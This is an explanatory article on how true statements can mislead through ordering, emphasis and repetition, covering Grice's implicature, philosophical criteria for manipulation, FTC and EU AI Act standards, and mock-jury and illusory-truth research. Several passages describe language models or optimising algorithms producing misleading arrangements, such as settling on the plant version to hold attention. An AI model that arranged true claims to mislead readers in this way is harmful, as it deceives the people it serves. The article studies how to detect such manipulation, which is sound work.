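# Detecting manipulative sequencing in AI-generated persuasive text

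## How can true statements mislead, and when is that manipulation?

Persuasive text aims to change what its readers believe or do, such as an advertisement, an editorial, a fundraising letter or a chatbot's answer to someone considering a medical treatment. Manipulative sequencing means ordering, weighting or repeating true statements in such a text so that readers believe something the statements do not support. Advertisers and politicians did this long before there were language models (AI systems that write prose on request). Language models make it easier because a user can ask for the same facts in any order and get a fluent text each time.

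According to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking, an automated fact-checker usually detects a claim, compares it with claims that people have already checked, retrieves documents and gives the claim a label such as true or false. A text made up entirely of true claims can pass such a check whatever order the claims are in.

### The plant and the restaurant

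Suppose that four things are true of a small town, and that nobody yet knows anything more about the matter:

- A plant opened upstream in May.
- Thirty residents fell ill in June.
- Inspectors found bacteria in one restaurant's kitchen.
- All 30 had eaten at that restaurant.

A reporter with these facts could write the following, which may go by the name of the restaurant version:

> Thirty residents fell ill in June. All 30 had eaten at one restaurant. Inspectors found bacteria in the restaurant's kitchen. A plant had opened upstream in May.

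The same reporter could also write the plant version:

> A plant opened upstream in May. In June, after the plant opened, 30 residents fell ill. The 30 who fell ill after the plant opened had all eaten at one restaurant. Inspectors found bacteria in the restaurant's kitchen.

A *claim* is a single statement that can be checked as true or false on its own, and both versions contain the same four. (The phrase "after the plant opened" adds no further claim, since June comes after May.) The versions differ in *arrangement*, which is the order, emphasis and repetition of the claims. The plant version opens with the plant, mentions it three times, and leaves the kitchen for the last sentence, which a hurried reader may never reach. *Selection*, by contrast, is the choice of which true claims to include, as when a reporter prints only the sentences about the plant and the illness.

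Each version also has an *implied conclusion*, which the text leads the reader to accept without stating it. The restaurant version implies that the restaurant made people ill, and the plant version implies that the plant did. The four claims support the first conclusion much better than the second. A shared meal and a contaminated kitchen are the sort of evidence that health inspectors look for, although the shared meal would mean little if the whole town eats at that restaurant, and the bacteria may be harmless. The claims about the plant give only a date and a location. They don't mention a discharge or whether the residents drink from the river. The plant conclusion is therefore unsupported, though it may still be true.

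For a reader who treats the claims purely as evidence, the arrangement cannot matter. Write *K* for "the kitchen caused the illness" and *W* for "the plant's waste water caused it". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the odds between them after reading:

odds of *K* against *W* after reading = odds before reading × Pr(claims | *K*) / Pr(claims | *W*)

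Here Pr(claims | *K*) is the probability that all four claims would hold if the kitchen were to blame. Reordering the claims or repeating one of them doesn't change that probability. If people who read the plant version blame the plant more often than people who read the restaurant version, something other than the four claims has influenced them. A *reordering test* compares what readers conclude from the same claims in different orders.

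*Paltering* is deliberately misleading someone with true statements. A *half-truth* is a true claim that misleads because it leaves out something that would change its meaning. "Thirty residents fell ill a month after a plant opened upstream" is a half-truth if the writer stops there, even if the writer had never heard about the kitchen. A writer can palter by selecting facts or by arranging them. The plant version includes all four claims, so it can be paltering without being a half-truth. This case is the hardest to detect because no fact is missing.

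### How readers get from the sentences to the conclusion

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how speakers convey more than their words state. He observed that people in conversation normally cooperate, and he grouped what cooperation requires under four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), tell the truth and have evidence for it (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). The maxim of manner includes the sub-rule "be orderly". A *conversational implicature* is something a listener must assume the speaker means in order to keep regarding the speaker as cooperative.

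Listeners expect a narrator to be orderly, so they assume that events happened in the order they are told. "Maria left her husband and moved to Lisbon" and "Maria moved to Lisbon and left her husband" are logically equivalent, since "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is, but most people would infer different histories of Maria's marriage from them. They would also infer a causal link, because they expect the narrator to be relevant and to have had some reason for putting these two facts side by side.

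A reader of the plant version can reach the plant's guilt by the same route:

1. The text is about an illness, and it opens with a plant.
2. The reader assumes that the writer is being relevant and orderly.
3. The opening of a plant would be irrelevant to an illness unless the two had some connection, and the most obvious connection is that the earlier event caused the later one.
4. The writer could foresee this thought and did nothing to prevent it, so the writer probably means it.

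This reasoning is sensible. It usually gives the right answer when the writer is honest, because honest writers tend to put what matters most first. Unlike the reader in the Bayes calculation, who ignored the arrangement, a real reader treats it as evidence about what the writer knows and thinks important. The inference fails when the writer is not cooperating. It can also fail when there is no writer in the ordinary sense, such as when a program chose the order because earlier readers clicked on it.

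Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. The reporter could add "nobody has linked the plant to the illness" without contradicting the rest of the paragraph. An honest editor can therefore often repair a misleading text with one sentence. But a reporter accused of paltering can always reply that the text never blamed the plant.

Chronological order does not prevent an account from misleading. In the example, the misleading plant version follows the calendar more closely than the restaurant version, which puts an event from May at the end. An explanation of an illness is best ordered by relevance to the illness, which can conflict with order in time.

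People have long disputed whether misleading someone with true statements is morally better than lying. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), argues that in general it is not. In one of her cases, a host wants to kill a guest who has a peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil and assures her, truthfully, that he put no peanuts in the dish. It is hard to see how the true wording makes his act any better. If Saul is right, the distinction between lying and misleading still matters for detection, because a fact-checker can catch a lie, but it does not determine which statements deserve attention.

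### How researchers measure a detector

Researchers who build detectors of misleading text report a few standard measures. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts, 100 of them misleading, and flags 80 of the misleading texts and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Its *recall*, the share of misleading texts it catches, is 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of sound texts it wrongly flags, is 10%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Precision depends heavily on how common misleading texts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were misleading, the same detector would flag 8 of them and 99 sound texts, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. The *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that the detector ranks a random misleading text as more suspect than a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and the AUC does not depend on how suspect a text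 must look before the detector flags it.

All four numbers can be calculated only after someone has sorted the texts into misleading and sound ones. That sorting is the difficult part when judging arrangement, because every text has some order, and most writers choose theirs with an effect in mind.

### Four criteria for manipulation

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts by broadly describing manipulation as getting a person to do something he or she was not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so the description is too broad to serve as a definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most proposed definitions into three families: influence that bypasses a person's reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. The first two matter more for texts, because pressure covers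 nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, which are hard to do by reordering sentences.

Noggle's entry also discusses the order in which facts are presented. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. A physician can give both figures but has to give one of them first. Defenders of "nudges" (subtle, deliberate, non-coercive steering towards better choices) sometimes conclude that choosing the order on purpose cannot be manipulative, since some order is unavoidable. Noggle replies that even if some influence is inevitable, this deliberate use of it may still be unacceptable. In his example, a passenger on a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into people on his way to a job interview, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just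 as it closes.

A doctor might say, "Most patients are home within a week. Nine in ten survive the operation. One in ten dies." The doctor means well and includes everything relevant, but puts the reassuring facts first. Philosophers, courts and companies have proposed or relied on at least four tests for manipulation, which give different answers about the doctor and about the plant.

**The implied conclusion is false or unsupported.** This criterion comes from the trickery family. Noggle proposed in a 1996 paper that beliefs, desires and emotions all have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short when it is false, and a pattern of attention falls short when a person dwells on something that matters less for the choice at hand. The latter is nearly a definition of misplaced emphasis, and it would cover a reader of the plant version who believes nothing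 false but spends the evening worrying about the river. By this criterion the plant version is misleading and the restaurant version is not. The doctor's case depends on what the patient concludes. "The risk is worth running" may be well supported, while "I will be fine" is not, and the same three sentences can lead one patient to the first conclusion and another to the second.

Proponents of these accounts disagree about whose standards determine whether a reason is bad. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers reasons he knows to be bad, while Jason Hanna thinks the reasons must actually be bad. A reporter who sincerely but carelessly believes the plant is guilty is therefore not a manipulator on Mills's account, but could be one on Hanna's. An evaluator of texts will find Hanna's version much easier to use. But it puts honest mistakes in the same class as paltering,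 so it seems more accurate to call what it detects "misleading arrangement" and leave the word "manipulation" for a later stage of the inquiry.

**The influence bypasses the reader's reasoning.** In the most influential version of this view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence" that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The general objection is that nagging and guilt trips are visible and still count as manipulation. This objection doesn't matter if we care only about texts, where readers can see the order of the sentences but usually find its effect on them hard to notice.

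The criterion fails to separate the two versions, because readers of the restaurant version are no more aware of the order's effect than readers of the plant version are. It also makes the well-meaning doctor a manipulator, since the framing of survival figures works largely outside awareness. And if "bypass" is read strictly, the criterion misses the plant version altogether, because a reader who follows Grice's four steps is reasoning the whole time. Massimo Renzo's account fits that version better. He holds that a manipulator leaves the victim's capacity to respond to reasons in place and exploits it, so that the victim falls short of acting well on the reasons there are, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Repetition and first position may work differently, since they could act through memory or attention without any inference about what the writer means. An arrangement can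 therefore exploit a reader's reasoning and literally bypass it at the same time.

Broadening the criterion to cover every non-rational influence makes it worse, because it would then include influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation. Noggle's counterexamples are dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking, both of which work partly on feeling.

One criterion for manipulation is that the writer intends to mislead. This intent is part of the definition of paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Suppose one doctor gives the good news first so that a frightened patient can take in the bad news, and another does it to get a signature on the consent form. Most people would judge the two differently even if their words were identical. But intent fails as a test for texts, because a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the words alone.

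Philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about the means, even if they are unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to inattentive relatives and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Michael Klenk goes further and treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method of influence reveals any real reasons to the person being influenced.

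Noggle's revised entry extends these disputes from people to software. He imagines an algorithm that tries variations of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. Given the four claims and the goal of holding readers' attention, such a program might well settle on the plant version even if nobody wanted to accuse the plant. One could respond that manipulation never needed intent, or that this is not manipulation, but Noggle expects many people to dislike both answers. Intermediate views hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense, that they exert "manipulation-like" influence, or that the designers are at fault for not taking enough care. On Klenk's view, the program's influence counts as manipulation outright if the way it operates shows no concern for whether readers get real reasons.

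One sign of manipulation is that the reader would object on finding out why the text was ordered as it was. In 1980 Robert Goodin proposed a test with two questions: is the interference deceptive, and is it contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it? One way to approach the second question is to imagine the writer explaining the order to the reader. "I put the restaurant first because the evidence points there" would annoy almost nobody, but "I put the plant first so that you would suspect it" would annoy most readers, including some who already suspected the plant. Many patients would be grateful to a doctor who said "I started with the good news so that you could hear the rest," though a patient who prides herself on wanting the numbers straight might resent it.

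This criterion has the advantage of leaving the judgment to the person being influenced, but it also has weaknesses. People object to conclusions as well as to methods, and the restaurant's owner will dislike the restaurant version however fair it is. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common and often benign, with courtship as her main example, so an autonomous person would not always reject them. And if someone objects only after the writer admits a motive, the objection is partly to that motive, so the criterion still depends partly on intent.

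Some philosophers have concluded that no set of conditions defines manipulation. Felicia Ackerman lists features associated with it, such as deceptiveness, pressure and inhibition of deliberation, and argues that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen holds that clear cases shade gradually into less clear ones. Anne Barnhill's more practical advice is to identify the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. This is probably the right approach for anyone who has to label texts. Two evaluators can compare labels such as "unsupported conclusion" or "readers object to the order", but they may mean different things by "manipulative" if they don't explain it.

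### Which criteria working standards adopt

US law dealt with true but misleading texts well before philosophers took an interest, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Donaldson v. Read Magazine* (1948) contains a much-quoted statement of the problem. In 1945 a group of publishing companies advertised a "$10,000 FIRST PRIZE PUZZLE CONTEST" in bold type almost an inch high. The advertisements used the word "puzzle" repeatedly and showed sample picture puzzles with generous clues, such as "the inventor of the phonograph and electric light". Ten rules appeared in small type in the lower left corner of a page, and about the middle of the ninth was a statement that a letter-writing competition would decide the prizes if contestants remained tied. The puzzles were so easy that 35,000 of the 90,000 people who sent in the first series solved all 80. The advertisements also gave the impression that $3 was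 the most a contestant might have to pay, when eligibility for the increased prizes required at least $9 and eventually as much as $42.

The Postmaster General found this fraudulent and ordered the post office to return the contest's mail to its senders. Two lower courts disagreed. The trial judge conceded that the text was long-winded and much of it in small print, but he held that a close reader could find the whole plan there: "Nothing is omitted, concealed or misrepresented." The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Black wrote for the Court that an advertisement can be "completely misleading although every sentence separately considered is literally true", either because the advertiser leaves out things he should have said or because he composes or prints the text in a misleading way.

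Those two causes are selection and arrangement. The contest misled mainly through arrangement, since the letter competition and the further fees were in the text for anyone who read hard enough. It also involved some selection, because the organisers knew from earlier contests that letters would decide the winners but presented them as a remote possibility. The Court considered the effect on "ordinary minds" and did not excuse the advertiser on the ground that an unusually acute reader might have worked out the terms.

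Later courts kept the principle and extended it. In 1962 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it in *Murray Space Shoe Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case about circulars that quoted satisfied customers. One customer, "J.T.", reported that after five months in the shoes her callouses had gone and her swollen ankles had straightened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had found that the shoes had no therapeutic or corrective effect on any disease, although they could relieve pain caused by ill-fitting shoes. The judges considered the overall impression rather than the technical meaning of each phrase. Like the plant version, J.T.'s report puts one event after another and leaves the reader to infer the cause, but the advertiser had also chosen which customers to quote, so both order and selection contributed to the impression.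 In *Peak Laboratories Inc v. United States Postal Service* (1977), a company accepted that officials could read an advertisement as a whole to decide what it represented, but argued that they could not do so to decide whether the representation was materially false. The Fifth Circuit saw no basis for the distinction.

*Donaldson* was a fraud case, and the Postmaster General had found that the advertisers contrived their text deliberately. The FTC's test for deception does not require intent. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* repeats this test. The agency judges an advertisement,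 including its format, by its *net impression*, which is what a reader takes from the text as a whole rather than from each sentence separately. An advertiser must make any qualification needed to prevent deception prominent and unambiguous, so placing it in the middle of Rule 9, as in *Donaldson*, would not be enough.

Nothing in this test concerns the advertiser's state of mind. Of the four criteria it takes only the first, the false or unsupported conclusion, and adds materiality. It is also confined to commerce. A rival restaurateur who printed either version in an advertisement could come under it, while a reporter or a campaigner would normally not. (In one corner of commerce, company earnings reports, US securities rules regulate emphasis itself by requiring that standard accounting figures appear at least as prominently as the company's own adjusted ones.)

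Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are all met. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The words "or the effect" considerably weaken the intent requirement, although "purposefully" keeps some of it for techniques that are manipulative without being deceptive. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 likewise describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people, and they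 distinguish lawful persuasion from the prohibited practices.

The Act draws on the first two criteria, with intent as one of two alternatives, and adds a harm requirement. Most badly arranged paragraphs would fall well short of this standard. The plant version could conceivably qualify if an AI system circulated it and readers who blamed the plant kept eating at the restaurant. The doctor's three sentences would not qualify, even if a chatbot delivered them, unless someone could show that they appreciably impaired the patient's ability to decide.

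AI companies have written their own definitions of manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's, which centres on exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* addresses arrangement more directly. It sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. Under the current text, dated 21 January 2026 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should never try to create false impressions, by methods including technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis and misleading implicature. This effectively bans paltering, and the document is the only one of these standards to use Grice's term "implicature".

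Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. That definition contains three of the criteria: the false conclusion, the attempt, and the reader's objection. The fourth is in its definition of manipulation, which is influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. The document also discusses a case similar to the doctor's, in which someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether anything could have been done. Anthropic does not want Claude simply to claim that nothing could. It suggests pointing out that hindsight creates a clarity that was not available at the time, and that grief reflects how much the owner cared. Anthropic regards this choice of emphasis as honest so long as it creates no false belief. It is less clear whether an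 owner who concludes "then it wasn't my fault" has acquired one.

Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so when a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude can write one that does not reflect its considered view without breaking them. The ban on selective emphasis would therefore not apply if a user requested the plant version as advocacy. Whether Claude should help with a manipulative text then depends on Anthropic's rules on harm, which call for weighing harms and benefits case by case. The document describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

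### What an evaluator can judge without knowing intent

Someone who has only the text cannot tell a palterer from a careless reporter, and for text from a language model, there is no agreement on what would count as intent. There may be indirect evidence. An instruction to the model to "make readers suspect the plant" would show what the user wanted, and a developer's records would show whether anybody had tested for misleading arrangements, which is roughly what matters on Klenk's negligence view. But evaluators outside the company rarely have access to either.

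An evaluator can apply the first criterion without any of this, by asking a number of readers what they concluded and comparing their answers with what the claims support. This is essentially the FTC's method, and it works the same way whether a person or a program arranged the claims. The evaluator must also decide how many misled readers are too many. In a footnote to its 1983 statement, the FTC settled on a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. Without that standard, an advertiser could mislead two in five readers and defend the ad on the grounds that most were not misled.

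Researchers can also test the reader's objection, though this takes more effort. They can show people the plant version, then the restaurant version, and, without mentioning anyone's motives, ask whether they mind having seen the first one alone. Some people will be reacting to the conclusion rather than the arrangement, so the question's wording would have to account for that.

A reordering test gives partial evidence of whether a text bypasses reason. If readers reach a different conclusion when the same claims appear in a different order, the order has had an effect that the evidence cannot account for. The test does not show whether readers drew Grice's inference or merely remembered the plant because the text named it three times. It also does not show which order misled them. To determine that, the evaluator has to work out what the four claims support.

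## How much do order, emphasis and repetition change what people believe?

Psychologists have tested for decades whether the order of information changes people's judgments, mostly using mock jurors. In some experiments, reordering the same evidence changed a large share of the verdicts, but in others it made no detectable difference.

### Evidence in the order of events

One of the largest effects comes from a mock trial. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) played 130 college students a recording of 100 sentences of evidence, based on the transcript of a real murder trial. Fifty sentences supported the prosecution's case for first-degree murder, and 50 supported the defendant's claim of self-defence. The students then heard a judge's instructions and chose between murder and not guilty.

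Every student heard all 100 sentences, and the prosecution always went first. Only the order within each side's 50 sentences varied. In *story order*, the sentences followed the events as they had happened, with causes before effects. In *witness order*, they came in the sequence in which witnesses had given them at the original trial, which jumped about in time. The share of students who chose "guilty" depended on both sides' orders:

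| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The gap between the extreme arrangements is 47 percentage points, and selection did not contribute to it. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 32 students, and the usual margin of error puts the true gap between about 26 and 68 points.

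When both sides used the same kind of order, the conviction rates were similar, at 59% and 63%. At a trial each lawyer arranges only one side's evidence, so the effects of order may largely cancel out if both lawyers are competent. Someone writing an article arranges both sides, and can tell the events they favour as a story and scatter the rest, roughly as the plant version does.

Pennington and Hastie explain the result with their story model. A juror first assembles the evidence into a causal story of what happened, filling gaps from general knowledge. The juror also learns from the judge what each verdict requires, then picks the verdict that best fits the story. Jurors find a story convincing when it is complete, consistent and plausible, and when no other story is as good. Order matters at the first step because evidence presented in the order the events happened is easier to assemble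 into a story.

Two earlier studies by the same pair had suggested that stories affect verdicts. In interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories. In a memory test, jurors tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, including sentences they had never heard. But a juror could have decided first and made up the story afterwards to justify it. The order experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed how easy each story was to build, and the verdicts changed with it.

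In a later paper, *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington warned judges that consistency and plausibility sway jurors too much, while the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference sway them too little. They noted that most of their cases were ordinary criminal trials, and that they had not studied extremely violent crimes or racially and politically charged ones. It is therefore an open question whether story order has as much force when readers already hold strong opinions on a subject.

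Hastie (2008) reports in *What's the story?* that jurors are more likely to reach the verdict that fits a story if a lawyer's opening statement has prepared them for it before any evidence appears. On selection, he describes McKenzie, Lee and Chen's (2002) finding that mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. A writer could therefore harm a view by including a weak case for it, even though a reader might take the inclusion as a sign of fairness.

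### The belief-adjustment model

The story experiment always put the prosecution first, so it can't show whether a writer gains by putting favourable evidence first or last. Psychologists call an advantage for early items a *primacy effect* and an advantage for late ones a *recency effect*. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model to predict which effect will occur.

In its simplest form the model represents belief as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and each item of evidence as a number between −1 and +1. After each item the reader adjusts:

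new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

The weight is the old belief if the evidence is negative, and one minus the old belief if it is positive. The stronger a belief is, therefore, the more a given piece of negative evidence lowers it and the less a given piece of positive evidence raises it. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the larger drop as the central assumption. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call it a contrast or surprise effect.

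Suppose a juror starts at 0.5 on whether the defendant is guilty. An eyewitness counts +0.6 and an alibi counts −0.6.

If the eyewitness comes first:

1. The evidence is positive, so the weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The new belief is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.
2. The alibi is negative, so the weight is the current belief, 0.8. The new belief is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

If the alibi comes first:

1. The weight is 0.5, and the new belief is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.
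2. For the eyewitness the weight is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the new belief is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The last item has more influence on the juror's final belief in both orders. A juror who followed Bayes' rule would end at a 0.5 probability of guilt in either order. An eyewitness who raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of guilt by four, and an equally strong alibi divides them by four.

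A little algebra shows how large the order effect should be. Call the strength of the positive item *p* and that of the negative item *n*, both without their signs. A positive item multiplies the juror's remaining doubt by 1 − *p*, and a negative item multiplies the belief itself by 1 − *n*. For a starting belief *S*, the two orders end at:

positive first: *S*(1 − *p*)(1 − *n*) + *p*(1 − *n*)

negative first: *S*(1 − *p*)(1 − *n*) + *p*

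The difference between the two orders is *p* × *n*, whatever the starting belief. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the distance from 0.32 to 0.68. If the two items had strengths of only 0.2 each, the difference would be 0.04. If both items are positive, their order has no effect, because each multiplies the doubt by 1 minus its strength, and the product is the same in either order.

The simple model predicts recency when the evidence conflicts, more of it when the conflicting items are strong, and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tests these predictions. Recency appeared with inconsistent evidence and was larger when the items were further apart in value. It persisted after participants received training meant to help them understand the task, which suggests that explaining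 order effects to readers may not protect them.

The step-by-step formula assumes that readers update their beliefs after every item, but many readers judge only once, at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this to change the result, and Qiao and Lagnado (2025) summarise the predictions in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*. If the items are few and simple, the first should have the most influence on a reader who judges at the end. If the material is complex, as in a trial, the last item should have the most influence even on such a reader, because people who can't hold everything in memory process it piece by piece.

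By this account, the plant version would be more persuasive if it opened with the plant, because it has four short sentences and one judgment at the end. A long investigative report on the same illness might mislead readers more if it ended with the plant. A detector that treated only the first position as suspicious would be wrong about half the texts that are most important to catch.

### Conflicting results on first and last

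Qiao and Lagnado tested the predictions on 159 people recruited online. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. It included four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Roughly half the participants judged the probability of guilt after each item, and the others judged it after each set of four.

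Those who judged item by item showed a clear recency effect. Their final estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted too. Among those who judged whole sets, order made no significant difference to the probability or the verdict, although Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted recency for material this complex. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. Their estimates averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance.

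The null results don't rule out a small effect, which is easy to miss with only about 40 to 50 people in each order. The study does provide good evidence that the way researchers ask for judgments can produce an order effect or remove most of it.

Qiao and Lagnado also had participants estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. When they put the item-by-item group's estimates into Bayes' rule, the results did not differ significantly at any stage from the beliefs people had reported. Yet final beliefs differed by 19 points between the two orders. If people combined the evidence roughly correctly, the most likely explanation is that the order changed how strong each item seemed, although small errors could also have built up over eight steps. Order is irrelevant under Bayes' rule only if the strength of the evidence stays fixed, and readers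 have to judge that strength as they go.

Other mock-jury studies have found both primacy and recency effects. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), D. C. Pennington (not the Pennington of the story experiment) kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of witnesses and testimony. He was testing a claim that recency effects pervade criminal trials, but he found a primacy effect, with guilty verdicts most common when the strongest incriminating witnesses and testimony came first. Qiao and Lagnado cite two more studies that found primacy effects, from 1983 and 1985, and a larger number, from 1959 to 2022, that found recency effects. In one of the recency studies, Costabile and Klein (2005) got more guilty verdicts when a single critical piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness rather than the first.

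Early evidence can also make a strong impression that fades. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a mock trial in which people who had seen only incriminating evidence by the halfway point leaned strongly towards conviction. After they had also seen the exonerating evidence, 32% convicted. The halfway result measures the effect of selection rather than order, because people had seen only one side's evidence by then.

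Persuasion researchers have also tested whether a one-sided message, such as a speech for a policy, is more persuasive with its best argument first or last. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar who reviews these experiments in his textbook *Persuasion*, concludes that the order makes little difference overall. Putting the best argument first could still help on some topics and hurt on others, with the effects canceling out in the average. But nobody has found a dependable advantage that a writer could exploit or a detector could look for.

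The null result on one-sided messages can be reconciled with the recency effects in trials. All the arguments in a one-sided speech support the same conclusion, and the belief-adjustment model predicts no order effect in that case. A search for bad ordering can therefore probably leave out advertisements made up of favourable facts. Any problem with such an advertisement is likely to come from the selection of facts. Order can have more effect in a text that includes serious evidence on both sides, which is also the kind of text that a fact-checker would be inclined to praise for its balance.

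### Repeating a claim

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which is known as the *illusory truth effect*. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first studies of the effect, by Hasher and colleagues. They asked people to rate true and false statements on obscure subjects, such as the claim that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness is jailed too. When the participants rated a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later, they rated the old ones as more valid, whether or not they were true.

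Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the spread of the ratings. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the difference was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random repeated statement would be rated truer than a random new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found a difference of 0.39 when it compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and 0.53 when it compared repeated statements with new ones.

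The size depends heavily on the material and on what people are doing when they first meet it:

| Condition in the studies pooled by Ye and colleagues | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary declarative statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines in social media format | 0.17 |
| People only read or heard the statement at first | 0.47 |
| People judged its truth at first | 0.10 |
| Someone marked it as false at first | −0.18 |

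The last value is negative because people who had received some sign that a statement was false later rated it as less true than a new statement. The kind of sign seems to matter. Correcting people after they had read the statement worked well, as did identifying an unreliable source, but a bare label such as "disputed" had no reliable effect. Ye and colleagues had very few studies of each kind, so the ranking is tentative.

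Repetition makes statements more believable even to people who have the relevant knowledge, and even when researchers pay for accurate answers, although it does not reliably do so for extremely implausible statements. General warnings that some of the statements would be false made no significant difference in the pooled data. That finding is shaky, because Ye and colleagues couldn't tell from many of the papers whether participants had received a warning, and at least one experiment found that a warning before the first reading does reduce the effect.

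The figure of 0.37 is for a single repetition, since Ye and colleagues excluded studies in which people encountered a statement twice or more before the test. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, researchers in 2020 repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter produced the largest rise in perceived truth, with only small gains after that. On this evidence, going from one mention to two matters more than going from five to ten, so counting how often a text mentions something is a poor guide to its influence.

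These experiments isolate repetition well, but they measure belief in the repeated statement. In a text made only of true claims, greater belief in each claim does no harm. Readers of the plant version already believe that a plant opened in May, so making that sentence more credible would not make them blame the plant more. If the three mentions mislead, they probably do so by keeping the plant in readers' minds when they look for a cause, and truth ratings don't measure that.

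Repetition might also make people believe a conclusion that a text only implies. In the results that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition worked at least as well when the second version kept the meaning but changed the wording (a standardised difference of 0.63), though only 16 of the 366 results tested this. A text that hints at the plant's guilt in several different ways might therefore make the accusation familiar before anyone states it, provided readers draw the conclusion each time. This is plausible, but the pooled studies don't test it, because their participants read stated claims.

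### Headlines and placement

A headline gives one claim more emphasis than any sentence in the body can. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the effect of this emphasis in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). One test article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% over the past year and fallen by 10% over the past decade. Some readers saw a headline about the rise, and others saw one about the decline. Both headlines were accurate and the article was the same, so the experiment changed the emphasis but not the selection of facts.

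For factual articles like this one, the misleading headline affected what readers remembered but not most of their inferences. Misleading headlines did distort readers' conclusions from opinion pieces, such as one about genetically modified food whose headline played up a minor point about health risks. Ecker and colleagues suggest that a headline biases how people interpret what follows, and that readers then struggle to correct the first impression. Readers can notice a mismatch between the headline and the article more easily when the article gives two plain numbers than when it makes an argument about risk.

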